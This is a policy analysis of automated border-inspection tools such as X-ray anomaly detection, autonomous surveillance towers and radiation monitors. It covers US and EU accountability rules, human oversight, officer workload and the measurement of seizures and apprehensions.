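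CBP does not yet meet all of them, since its scanners cannot attach an officer's decision to the image. From fiscal 2015 to 2018, CBP also set its target for the share of major violations caught in private vehicles below the rate it was already reporting, according to *CBP should update internal policies for inspections, GAO says*. If automation had lowered the rate slightly, CBP could still have met its target.

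Confirming that a trailer is empty is probably the inspection task that comes closest to meeting the conditions. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) says carriers declare about 20% of cargo units empty and suggests these could go through a separate automated lane. It describes one algorithm with an accuracy of 97.2% and a false-negative rate of 0.4%. Another, in *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning* (2016), was trained only on images of empty containers and reached 99.2%.

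Suppose carriers declare 100,000 trailers empty and 100 of them contain cargo. If the 0.4% is the share of loaded trailers that the algorithm classifies as empty, the algorithm will most likely miss none of the 100. Officers might have to review only the few thousand images that the algorithm could not confirm as empty, instead of all 100,000.

An "empty" result is also easy to audit, because an officer can open the doors and look. If officers open 3,000 trailers that the software has classified as empty and find no cargo, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such trailers is loaded. The agency would learn almost nothing about drugs hidden in cars from the same number of searches.

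However, the result covers only the cargo space, and a load of freight is far easier to detect than a small package in an otherwise empty trailer. An agency would need separate evidence before it stopped asking officers to look for hidden compartments.

Some clerical tasks are also good candidates for less human review. DIRVA, the Lithuanian customs system, already reads wagon numbers and rejects poor images, and an analyst who opens the case may notice a mistake. Checking a trailer full of one declared product is harder to automate, because the software has to identify the product and detect a small amount of something else among it.

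Automatic clearance would be hardest to justify for private cars, because they have no manifest, contraband is extremely rare in them, and smugglers can use many different hiding places. But it would also save the most image review, because private cars would supply most of the images if CBP reached its scanning targets.

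## Who is accountable when an automated tool is wrong?

The people harmed by a border tool's mistake rarely chose the tool or set its threshold. When software marks a spare gearbox as a suspicious package, the driver may lose an hour in secondary inspection. A carrier may lose a day while officers unload a trailer, and the importer generally pays for the unloading. A traveller with an out-of-date database record waits in the referral queue, and in the worst case an officer refuses them entry. If software gives a drug shipment a low score, the people harmed are far from the border and will never hear about the scan.

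Officers can also take the blame, whether they follow a false alarm or ignore a correct one. Ignoring a correct alarm usually looks worse afterwards than it did at the time. If one car in 10,000 carried contraband, only about one in 930 alarms from the detection aid in the 2025 airport experiment would be correct. An officer who dismissed 50 alarms a shift would be right 99.9% of the time, yet would release a smuggler about once every 19 shifts. If police later found the drugs, an investigator would see from the file that the aid had marked the package with a red frame and the officer had dismissed it.

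### Tracing one mistake

Suppose police find drugs in a truck a week after it crossed the border. To work out who was responsible, investigators need the scan, the software's score, the threshold in force that day, and a record of what the officer saw and did. If the score was 0.58 and the threshold was 0.6, the officer never received a flag, and investigators should question the manager who approved the threshold. If the score was 0.9 and the officer dismissed the flag, they should ask how long the officer had to decide and how many false flags came before it.

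Without those records, the two cases look the same. Lithuanian Customs could look both up in DIRVA, but CBP would have to piece the events together from separate systems.

A single miss is weak evidence that anyone did a bad job, because any workable threshold lets some contraband through. A manager who tested the software and accepted a 5% miss rate may have made a reasonable choice, unlike one who never asked for the miss rate. Outsiders can tell which of these happened only if the agency publishes error rates, and it rarely does. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that contractors supplied most of the AI tools that CBP's parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), had listed publicly. Only 16% of the entries for those tools included performance metrics.

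People also need a way to contest a result. In the United States, a driver has little to contest, because officers at the border may search a vehicle without a warrant or any suspicion, so a false flag does not make the search unlawful. In *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004), the Supreme Court allowed officers to remove and take apart a fuel tank without suspicion. Travellers whom officers keep stopping because of a mistaken database match can ask the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program to correct it, but a driver whose car merely looked odd on an X-ray has no record to correct.

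Travellers who are refused entry have a clearer remedy in Europe. Under the Schengen Borders Code, officers who refuse entry to a visitor from outside the EU must give their reasons in writing, and the visitor can appeal. This right covers only refusals, so it does not help someone who missed a flight because a gate did not open.

### The "principal basis" test

The White House budget office, OMB, set the current American rules in an April 2025 memo. The strictest apply only to "high-impact" tools, those whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions affecting rights or safety.

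OMB presumes that certain tools are high-impact when they serve as such a basis. They include law-enforcement tools that track individuals, detect weapons or identify people by their faces, and tools that assess the risk posed by foreigners seeking entry. An agency can decide that a particular tool does not meet the definition, but an official must document that decision.

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

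- test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world results;
- assess its likely impact, get a review from someone in the agency who did not help develop it, and obtain a signature from the person who accepts the risk;
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes;
- train operators to interpret its output;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
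- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any high-impact tool that did not meet the requirements. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still follow the requirements where practicable. CBP could therefore try an anomaly detection algorithm in a few live lanes before meeting all seven requirements.

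The signature gives each high-impact tool a named decision-maker, at least inside the agency. But the memo does not require agencies to publish that name, the impact assessment or the error rates. They must publish a list of their AI uses and, as far as law and policy allow, their reasons for any waiver or for deciding that a use presumed to be high-impact is not.

### How Homeland Security applies the test

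Nextgov reported that DHS's January 2026 AI inventory contained 238 entries. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department classed as high-impact and 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. For most of the 46, the department's reason was that the tool only supported a decision. Another 108 were outside the high-impact category from the start.

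Hysen (2024), then the department's chief AI officer, explained this reasoning more fully in *AI at DHS* when applying a similar memo from the Biden administration. That memo presumed that tracking people for law enforcement was "rights-impacting". Hysen concluded that CBP's autonomous towers were not, because their software determined whether an object was a person and agents reviewed every alert before deciding what to do. Hysen would have reached a different conclusion if the software had predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts had sent agents out without human review.

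Hysen ordered CBP to meet the minimum requirements for the towers anyway, by February 2025, because of public interest in them. The department did put a pedestrian body scanner in the strict category. When that scanner detects a possible weapon, a pat-down follows.

Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* criticised the decision on the towers, arguing that the department appeared to exempt tools whenever a person reviewed their output, even if the tools were part of a process that affected people's rights. A tower alert is meant to send agents to find and detain people. The article also pointed out that people tend to defer to automated output, which weakens human review as a safeguard.

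The department's argument works best for false alerts, because an agent who sees a cow in the picture can cancel the alert before anyone suffers. But if the tool raises no alert, the agent won't consider sending a patrol. Under OMB's 2025 memo, a tool can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The memo's description of AI risk also includes software that "silently declines to take an action", as a tower would if it labeled a lost hiker as an animal.

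The towers may also be getting closer to meeting one of Hysen's conditions for changing the decision. General Dynamics hopes their software will be able to label rifles and large backpacks. If it can, and agents treat those labels as evidence of smuggling, the software will be doing more than distinguishing people from animals.

An agency could measure whether a tool is a principal basis for decisions by hiding its flags from officers in a random sample of cases. Suppose officers refer 90% of flagged cars when they can see the flag, but only 20% when it is hidden. The flag would then change the outcome for about 70 of every 100 flagged cars, and it would be hard to say the software merely supports officers' decisions. If the figures were 25% and 20%, the department's description of the software as support would be fair. DHS does not appear to have published such a test.

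The inventory has other weaknesses as an accountability tool. According to Nextgov, the department's inspector general found that DHS had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including a face recognition system. For the 2024 inventory, CBP gave the same statement about every rights- or safety-impacting tool that had not received an extension, saying that it had identified and mitigated the risks and that the details might be too sensitive to publish.

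In September 2025, CBP adopted its own directive, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting*, which covers high-impact decisions and impact assessments. But its public reporting has remained uneven. In July 2026, three months after OMB's compliance deadline, DHS published an updated inventory that filled in most of the missing risk information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). CBP removed the high-impact label from a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had entered. Unless CBP published its reasons elsewhere, this appears to fall short of OMB's rule.

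A high-impact label does not guarantee an appeal either. In the same update, the US Transportation Security Administration newly classed a screening tool as high-impact but marked its appeal process as "not applicable". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the tool's output could lead to someone being unable to travel or losing their liberty.

### Privacy rules for towers and sensors

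A surveillance tower can harm people's privacy even when it classifies everything correctly. According to The Intercept (2025), DHS warned in 2014 that border cameras might record people entering a doctor's office or attending a rally.

GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2024) examined whether the instructions for each surveillance technology addressed six privacy protections, covering what staff may collect, how they may use it, when they may share it, how they must secure it, how long they may keep it, and how supervisors check compliance. According to EFF, CBP's policies for towers, ground sensors and aerostats (tethered balloons carrying radar or cameras) addressed none of the six.

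The auditors applied a lenient standard, giving a policy credit if it discussed a protection to any degree. CBP's policy for openly worn body cameras addressed all six protections, so covering them all was feasible.

CBP answered that it covers these protections in its privacy impact assessments, which it writes for the public. GAO replied that these assessments can leave out sensitive details and may cover several technologies without naming them, so an agent cannot rely on them as instructions. If no policy limits how long staff may keep a recording, a supervisor will struggle to hold anyone responsible for keeping it too long. The audit does not show that anyone misused footage.

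CBP agreed to correct its policies and expected to finish by November 2025, but GAO still listed its recommendation to do so as open in January 2026. GAO had also recommended that the department's civil rights office assess surveillance technologies for bias. The office's officials said they did not know about every technology in use and had not done a full civil rights impact assessment for a decade. In June 2025, the department asked GAO to drop the bias recommendations because it had sent layoff notices to the office's staff. GAO refused, noting that the law still provides for the head of that office.

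### Which border tools the EU AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classifies tools first by their intended purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including several in border control. The table shows how that list applies to the kinds of tools used at borders.

| Tool | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detector such as iBorderCtrl | High-risk | The list includes polygraphs and similar tools |
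| Software that scores a traveller's risk | High-risk | It assesses a risk posed by a person |
| Camera system that detects people at the border | High-risk | It detects people for border control |
| Gate that compares a face with the passport chip | Probably not high-risk | The list excludes checking travel documents and one-to-one face verification |
| Gate that searches stored faces to find out who someone is | Probably high-risk | It identifies people |
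| Scan software that looks for people hidden in trucks | Probably high-risk | It detects people |
| Scan software that looks for drugs or undeclared goods | Probably not high-risk | It examines goods |

Cargo-image software largely falls outside the Act's high-risk rules unless its purpose is to find people. Every item on the border list concerns people, and according to a recital, AI used in customs authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law-enforcement AI. On this reading, DIRVA, which looks for undeclared goods, is probably exempt. If so, the Act would not require Lithuania to test the system's accuracy or keep its logs, even though a wrong score could delay a carrier for hours.

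The American rules could apply to cargo software more easily, because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes weapon detection by law enforcement and the enforcement of trade restrictions. But CBP could argue that an officer reads the image and the software only assists, as DHS has argued for other tools.

European suppliers will find that argument harder to make. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under these guidelines, although the supplier needs it to comply with the rules. The Act has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a preparatory task and do not materially influence decisions. A supplier of border cameras might try to use this exception, but it never applies to systems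 that profile people.

Article 14 of the Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 also has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each accepted 14% of wrong matches, as Sydney's passport officers did with fraudulent photographs, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same wrong match only about 2% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a close resemblance that fools one officer is likely to fool the other.

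Border control can be exempt from the two-person rule, but only where applying the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law. An airport could not drop the second check just because it was short of staff. The rule also does not apply to ordinary passport gates, since comparing one face with one passport is not remote identification.

The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. But suppliers and authorities register border systems in a non-public part of the EU's database, so travellers may find it hard to learn that a system exists.

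Most of these duties do not yet apply. Amendments postponing them took effect on July 27, 2026, days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems, including border tools, now start on December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

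Some older systems have longer to comply with the EU's AI Act. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The original Act gave AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases, including the Entry/Exit System, until the end of 2030 if they were in service before August 2027. If one of those components misidentifies a visitor in 2029, the visitor might therefore have to rely on older data protection and border law.

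### Can an officer answer for the machine?

Both sets of rules depend heavily on human oversight. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, because they cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. Such policies can make a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt, and let the agency and the supplier shift responsibility to the person overseeing it.

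In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator nearest to an automated system that fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the operator may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and its designers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on the control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

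Some border jobs fit Elish's description well. An officer monitoring ten busy British gates has about two seconds per passenger. If an impostor gets through, that officer was formally in charge but had almost no chance of preventing it. An officer in a scanning lane who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms is in a similar position.

The best reply to Green is that border officers often have information the software lacks. They can check a radiation alarm against the manifest, or open the boot to see what the software has marked. People can also find targets that an aid misses, as the screeners in the 2025 airport experiment did. Without an officer, the driver would also have nobody to hear an objection.

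This reply is convincing for tools whose alerts an officer can check against other evidence, if the officer has enough time and the authority to disagree. It fails for deception scores, which officers cannot check, and for scans that software clears, which officers never see.

Green's proposal takes account of this difference. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to show that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public should then be able to review and approve that case. Green does not call for removing people from decisions. For a scanning lane, CBP would have to test officers with the software at realistic speeds and false-alarm rates. This would take time and money, and publishing the full results could show smugglers which hiding places the software misses. CBP could give the detailed results to GAO and Congress and publish only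 overall rates.

Responsibility for a missed shipment would then rest mainly with the official who accepted the software's hit rate and threshold. OMB already requires that official's signature for high-impact tools. If CBP also disclosed who signed and what miss rate they accepted, Congress could question that official instead of an officer who never saw the scan.

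## Do these tools reduce officers' work?

Checking a machine's output properly takes staff time, and saving staff time is one of the main reasons agencies buy automated tools. Scanners save time when they replace a search by hand. According to CBP figures quoted in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Border Enforcement, Security, and Trade (BEST) Facilitation Act of 2024* (2024), an examination takes 8 minutes with a scanner, while a physical examination takes 120 minutes.

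However, most scans ahead of the booth do not replace a search, because officers would have let the car through without one. The effect on total work is

change in staff time = *Nr* + *Rs* − *Ae*

where *N* is the number of images and *r* the time to read each, *R* is the number of referrals that result and *s* the time each takes, and *A* is the number of physical examinations avoided and *e* the time each would have taken.

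Suppose officers in secondary inspection would otherwise search 1,000 vehicles by hand, which would take 2,000 hours. Scanning them all takes 133 hours, and searching the 10% with anomalies takes another 200, so the scanner saves about 1,670 hours. Now suppose 1,000 cars drive through a portal ahead of the booth, and officers would have searched none of them. Reading the images at 30 seconds each takes about eight hours, and a few referrals add two or three more. The portal therefore adds about 11 hours of work, though it may find drugs that officers would have missed.

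Claims of large savings depend on what CBP would have done without the scanners. The Senate committee repeats a CBP figure of $1 billion a year in operating savings from scanners and other technology, without giving the method. CBP made 9.2 million scans in fiscal 2023. If it counted 112 minutes saved for each one, the total would be 17 million hours, or the work of more than 8,000 full-time officers. A saving of $1 billion would then equal about $58 an hour, a plausible cost for an officer, so CBP may have calculated its figure in a similar way. But it would never have searched 9.2 million vehicles and containers by hand, so most of the saving would be hypothetical.

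Faster scanners also produce more images to read. Drive-through machines can scan 50 trucks an hour, compared with seven for older equipment, according to the trade publication FreightWaves. If each image takes 30 seconds to read, an hour of scanning produces 25 minutes of reading instead of 3.5. A portal in Laredo, Texas, can scan more than 150 containers an hour, according to Transport Topics' *CBP Installs X-Ray Scanner for Containers at Texas Port*. At full speed, it would produce at least 75 minutes of reading every hour, which is more than one officer could do.

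According to Sabatino, CBP made over 17 million large-scale scans in fiscal 2025, almost twice as many as in 2023. The average time spent reading each scan would have had to fall by about 46% to keep total reading time from rising.

### A workload budget

About 76 million passenger vehicles a year enter the United States across the southwest border. CBP aims to scan 40% of them, which would produce about 30.5 million images a year. CBP learned in its portal trials how long officers take to read an image, but GAO does not give the figure. The estimate below assumes 30 seconds per image, the time Lithuanian analysts have for a railway wagon.

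The budget uses the fiscal 2024 referral rate of about 0.46% of scanned cars and assumes that each referral takes 30 minutes of an officer's time. It then compares current practice with software that halves the reading time but raises the referral rate to 1%.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 30.5 million | 30.5 million |
| Reading time per image | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
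| Total reading time | 254,000 hours | 127,000 hours |
| Referrals | 140,000 | 305,000 |
| Total referral time | 70,000 hours | 153,000 hours |
| **Total** | **324,000 hours** | **280,000 hours** |

Software that halves the reading time therefore reduces total officer time by only 14%, and sends another 165,000 drivers to secondary inspection. If the referral rate stayed at 0.46%, total officer time would fall by 39%. Each additional 0.1 percentage point in the referral rate adds as much officer time as spending 1.8 seconds longer on every image.

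CBP's published times can replace the assumed 30 minutes, but they vary widely. A referral might take about 8 minutes if an officer scans the car again and finds nothing, or 120 minutes if officers have to search it fully.

| Time per referral | Total without software | Total with software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 273,000 hours | 168,000 hours | −39% |
| 30 minutes | 324,000 hours | 280,000 hours | −14% |
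| 120 minutes | 535,000 hours | 737,000 hours | +38% |

The software stops saving time once the average referral takes more than about 46 minutes. If referrals take 120 minutes with a full physical examination and 8 minutes without one, the average passes that point when more than a third of them need the examination. The assumed average of 30 minutes means that about one in five need it.

CBP's times may not apply well to cars. The Senate committee does not specify whether the times measure officers' labour or how long the vehicle spends in inspection. The two can differ, since two officers working on a car for an hour use two hours of labour. The 8 minutes covers a whole scanner examination, so it cannot be used in place of the 30 seconds for reading a portal image. If each of the 30.5 million portal scans took 8 minutes of an officer's time, CBP would need about four million hours a year.

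The budget also leaves out trucks. At 120 minutes each, the roughly 15,000 truck referrals in fiscal 2024 would take about 30,000 hours, more than twice as long as that year's car referrals at 30 minutes each.

### Why portals stand idle

About 260 officers, each working 1,250 hours a year, could do the 324,000 hours of work in the budget. CBP's commissioner said the 2025 budget law will pay for 5,000 additional officers, according to GAO testimony to Congress (MacLeod, 2026, *Northern Border Security*).

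But GAO found that all four field offices with preprimary scanners were sometimes short of staff for them. The port with the idle truck portals never received the extra officers it needed to read images.

Part of the explanation is that somebody has to be available even when few vehicles are coming through. CBP has bought 90 low-energy portals for the southwest border. If they produced all 30.5 million images, each portal would average about 39 images an hour over the year, which would take 19 minutes to read. Assigning one reader to each portal around the clock would take 788,000 hours a year, three times as much as the reading itself. One reader would also be too few during a rush at a busy crossing.

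Remote command centres reduce this waste because an officer can read images from several portals, but they cannot remove it entirely because many crossings are busy at the same times of day. They also need equipment that CBP does not yet have at every port. In its fiscal 2021 scanning plan, CBP said new technology would let it scan every vehicle without many more officers. The common image viewer CBP wants could save time without changing how many vehicles officers refer, so its benefit is more predictable than that of anomaly detection algorithms.

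Congress has considered having other staff read the scans. The Senate bill would have created a five-year pilot in which image technicians, who are not law-enforcement officers, read scans at 12 regional command centres. They would recommend whether to release or inspect a vehicle, and a CBP officer would decide. This would reduce officers' work by moving some of it to technicians.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the pilot would need 200 technicians and 40 supervisors and support staff. It would cost $168 million from 2024 to 2029, of which only $15 million was for connecting the ports to the command centres. At 1,250 hours each, 200 technicians could spend 250,000 hours reading images, almost exactly the amount in the budget above. The match is partly a coincidence, because the estimate also covered other kinds of traffic and assumed that technicians would read only some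 of the images.

The Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in April 2024. A House member introduced a similar bill in February 2025, but Congress.wiki's *BEST Facilitation Act* (2025) lists no progress since. The bill would have required CBP to report on how the technicians affected the share of contraband that officers intercept.

CBP has not published its own staffing estimate. MeriTalk reported that Hassan asked for answers about scanner staffing by July 7, 2026, but no reply appears to be public.

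### The people who watch the towers

On the Canadian border, the Border Patrol has added surveillance equipment faster than staff to monitor it. The specialists who watch camera and sensor feeds there also answer agents' radio calls and write intelligence reports. At the end of fiscal 2024, the Border Patrol had filled 88 of its 115 posts for these specialists, or 77%, according to MacLeod. The share filled ranged from 92% in the Spokane sector to 57% in Swanton, where arrests rose from 1,563 in fiscal 2019 to 19,773 in fiscal 2024.

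The number of people doing this job was the same as six years earlier. According to GAO, the Border Patrol had 105 posts for the specialists' predecessors at the end of fiscal 2018, and 17 were vacant, which also leaves 88 people. From the end of fiscal 2019 to the end of fiscal 2024, the Border Patrol installed 28 more camera towers and 1,450 more ground sensors, increasing the number of sensors by roughly 40%.

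Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so even a full staff of 88 could keep only about 18 on duty at a time, or roughly two for each of the eight sectors. Officials in three sectors told GAO that their communications centres were short of staff and that this reduced their ability to monitor the equipment.

Pay is one reason specialists leave. They start at grade 5 or 7 on the 15-grade federal scale and can rise to grade 9 without becoming supervisors, and officials said many move to better-paid government jobs. The senior official in charge of workforce planning told GAO that the Border Patrol expected specialists to leave and had no plans to improve recruitment or retention. After GAO recommended such a plan in February 2026, the department agreed to hire more specialists and consider a retention payment. It expects to finish this work by January 2027.

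In 2022, CBP expected that autonomous systems would need fewer people to monitor them. That is plausible, but the Canadian border had only three autonomous towers in September 2024, too few to provide much evidence yet.

The time such a tower saves also depends on how carefully people watched the old cameras. At the site where one dispatcher handled 32 cameras in 2005, each camera received at most 45 minutes of staff time a day. If an autonomous tower sends 100 alerts a day, checking them at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes. The tower would probably detect many more people than an overloaded dispatcher could, but it would not reduce the monitoring work.

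More detections can also create more work for patrols. If five of the 100 alerts each require two agents to go out for an hour, the response takes ten hours of staff time, 12 times as much as checking the alerts.

### Measured savings

The clearest before-and-after figures on staff time come from radiation monitors. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) describes new alarm settings the laboratory developed for CBP. Most monitors had used the same settings everywhere and relied mainly on the total amount of radiation. The laboratory analysed each monitor and the cargo passing through it, then chose settings that gave more weight to the energy of the radiation, which helps distinguish a load of tiles from a threat.

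CBP began introducing the settings in April 2014. Alarms fell by an average of 78% at seaports and 44% at land crossings. The laboratory counted 230,000 fewer alarms a year and 57,000 hours saved, or about 15 minutes per alarm. It said that CBP had moved more than 88 officers to other duties and that the monitors had become better at detecting real threats.

The fall in alarms is convincing even without a comparison group, since a change in cargo is unlikely to have caused a drop that large. The staffing figures are less certain. The laboratory developed the settings itself, and it does not explain whether anyone timed the officers or just multiplied the number of alarms by a standard 15 minutes. Dividing 57,000 hours by 88 officers gives only about 650 hours each, roughly a third of a working year.

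The figure may be low because staffing needs don't fall in proportion to the number of alarms. Suppose a port keeps an officer beside a monitor all day to handle 20 alarms, which take five hours in total. Cutting the alarms to ten saves 2.5 hours of work, but the officer still has to wait at the monitor for the next one. If alarms become rare enough for the officer to work elsewhere and respond only when needed, the port recovers the waiting time too.

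GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) found that monitors at some busy ports still sounded too many nuisance alarms for officers to do other work between them, even with the new settings. The department planned to buy between 150 and 250 better monitors for busy ports from fiscal 2018 to 2020.

New monitors can add to officers' work by raising more nuisance alarms. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reported that the replacement programme was more than three years late and that the monitors being tested had higher nuisance-alarm rates than those already in use. The department later dropped a planned second phase of purchases. Changing the software on existing monitors can reduce the work. CBP added machine-learning software to at least 60 monitors at seaports, and officials said that it had reduced nuisance alarms at one port, according to HSToday.

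CBP does not appear to have published any study that uses a comparison group to measure how its scanners, image algorithms or towers affect staff time. It could run one fairly cheaply. In a scanning lane, it could turn an algorithm on in randomly chosen weeks and compare how long officers spend reading images and handling referrals in weeks with and without it. Defense One reported that the department planned to add artificial intelligence to 148 existing towers in 2026. If CBP upgraded them in random order, it could compare staff hours on upgraded towers with hours on those not yet upgraded.

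## Do these tools change what is caught and who crosses?

Agencies usually judge their equipment by the drugs they seize and the people they arrest. Both counts depend on two quantities:

number caught = number of attempts × share caught

The Border Patrol knows how many people it arrests, which it calls apprehensions, but not how many cross. When apprehensions rise or fall, it therefore cannot tell from the count alone whether the number of people crossing or the share caught has changed. The table illustrates this with invented monthly figures for a stretch of border with a new tower.

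| What happened | Crossers | Share caught | Apprehensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tower | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Agents detect more people | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| More people come | 1,200 | 50% | 600 |
| People stay away or walk around | 800 | 50% | 400 |
| Smugglers learn to slip past | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Agents detect more, and some people stay away | 800 | 62.5% | 500 |

In the last row, the tower has had two large effects, but the number of apprehensions is the same as before. The weight of drugs seized can also stay the same despite such effects, and it depends on how much smugglers put in each load.

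National totals are also hard to interpret. In a study for DHS by the research organisation RAND, *Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures*, Treyger, Robbins and colleagues (2020) point out that apprehensions fell from 1.6 million in 2000 to 304,000 in 2017 as the government added agents, fences and equipment. Many people took the decline as a sign that enforcement was deterring migrants. Apprehensions then more than tripled by 2019, although spending on enforcement continued.

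Dividing apprehensions by all the crossers that agents know about doesn't solve the problem either, because better equipment changes how many they know about. Suppose 1,000 people cross, and agents catch 500 and see another 100 get away. The known catch rate is 83%. With new towers, agents catch 550 of the next 1,000 and see 300 others get away. The true catch rate has risen from 50% to 55%, but the known rate has dropped to 65%.

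DHS has also estimated the total number of crossers, including those nobody saw. When RAND did its study, these estimates existed only by year and by sector, which is far too coarse to show the effect of one tower.

### What an "asset assist" can show

The Border Patrol has tried to link its results to particular equipment. When agents record an apprehension or seizure, they also record whether a camera, sensor, dog team or other asset contributed to it (an "asset assist"). Recording this became mandatory in 2014, and in 2016 the Border Patrol added more types of equipment to the list of assets.

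GAO's *Southwest Border Security* (2017) found serious errors in these records. Over several months in 2016, agents in the Rio Grande Valley sector in Texas recorded about 500 assists from Integrated Fixed Towers, although the sector had no such towers. They kept doing so after auditors raised the matter with headquarters. In the Tucson sector, one station entered its older radar towers as "other", although headquarters wanted them listed as Integrated Fixed Towers. The "other" category made up nearly 16% of assists in Tucson and 23% in the Rio Grande Valley.

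Officials suggested that some agents did not understand the data field or rushed through it to get back to other duties. The training slides did not explain what the data were for, and in 2017 the Border Patrol was using the data only to answer requests from outside agencies. It agreed to improve the training.

Even accurate records of tower assists would not measure what a tower adds. Suppose agents record a tower assist for 200 of 500 apprehensions. If they would have caught 150 of those 200 people anyway, for example by following footprints, the tower added only 50 apprehensions. Someone who sees the tower and turns back leaves no record. Treyger and colleagues also note that nobody can compare assists before and after a tower arrives, because a tower has no assists before it exists.

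### Scanning suspects or scanning everyone

Sabatino of CBP told Congress that the agency's large-scale scanners were clearly effective, because more than 17 million scans in fiscal 2025 had led officers to seize 110,000 pounds of narcotics. The scans had also led them to about $2.2 million in undeclared currency and 66 hidden passengers.

That is about one pound of drugs per 155 scans, but the finds are uneven. In November 2025, officers in Laredo found nearly 2,000 pounds of methamphetamine in one truck, as much as 300,000 scans yield on average. The total covers sea containers, trains and road vehicles, and Sabatino did not estimate how much of it officers would have found without a scan. Hassan has asked CBP what proportion of drug seizures at land ports involved scanners in each of the last five years. An answer would help, but "involved" has the same weakness as "assist".

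According to an unconfirmed figure attributed to CBP, over 90% of drug seizures from 2017 to 2021 came from scans of about 2% of passenger vehicles, which officers had already picked for secondary inspection. This suggests that scanning every vehicle would add little, but it is unclear whether the figure covers all drug seizures or only those in which a scanner played a part. If it covers only the latter, it is very weak evidence, because nearly all the large scanners were in secondary inspection during those years.

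Even if 90% of drug seizures come from the 2% of cars that officers pick for scanning, that does not show that the other 98% were nearly free of drugs. Suppose a million cars arrive and officers pick 20,000, which carry 50 loads. They find 45 of these, and dogs and booth officers find another five in the remaining 980,000 cars. The picked cars then account for 90% of the seizures, whether the other cars carried five loads or 50. If they carried only the five that were found, scanning them all would add nothing. If they carried 50, then 45 got through, and portals with a hit rate of 80% would find 36 of them, or about one for every 27,000 extra scans.

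The number of additional catches is

extra catches = *L* × *h* × (1 − *b*)

where *L* is the number of loads in the newly scanned vehicles, *h* is the hit rate of the scanner and its reader, and *b* is the share of detectable loads that officers would catch without the scan. CBP knows none of the three precisely. Its random inspections could help it estimate *L* and *b*.

Better-documented figures also suggest that scanning ahead of the booth has a much lower yield. GAO counted 8,400 incidents over five years, or about 1,700 a year, in which large scanners at land ports helped find people or contraband. The portals ahead of the booths were involved in 82 seizures in the year to May 2025, about 5% of that annual average, although they probably accounted for most passenger-vehicle scans by then. The comparison is rough because the 8,400 incidents include trains and hidden people.

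The low yield is a reason to scan suspicious vehicles first, but it does not rule out scanning the others as well.

When every car is scanned, smugglers cannot avoid a scan by looking harmless, as they can when only some cars are selected. The driver with 200 pounds of methamphetamine at Calexico was in a lane for vetted travellers. Some smugglers may also stop trying if they know that every car is scanned, and seizures would then fall because the scanners were deterring them.

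Scanning only some lanes or crossings has less of this effect, because smugglers can switch to the others. CBP's plans still leave out nine passenger crossings on the Mexican border. Seizures at a port with new portals could therefore fall while the total amount of drugs entering the country stayed the same. CBP would also have to look at seizures and random inspections at neighbouring crossings to detect this.

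### Nearly every container at Douala

The Port of Douala in Cameroon has scanned almost every container for years. Pekassa Nsangou (2026) describes the results on behalf of Cameroon Customs in *Scanner inspection of containers*. Until 2016, customs scanned only containers that it selected as risky or that met certain other conditions. The government then ordered scans of all imports and exports. The port now has four scanners, and each can handle up to 100 containers an hour.

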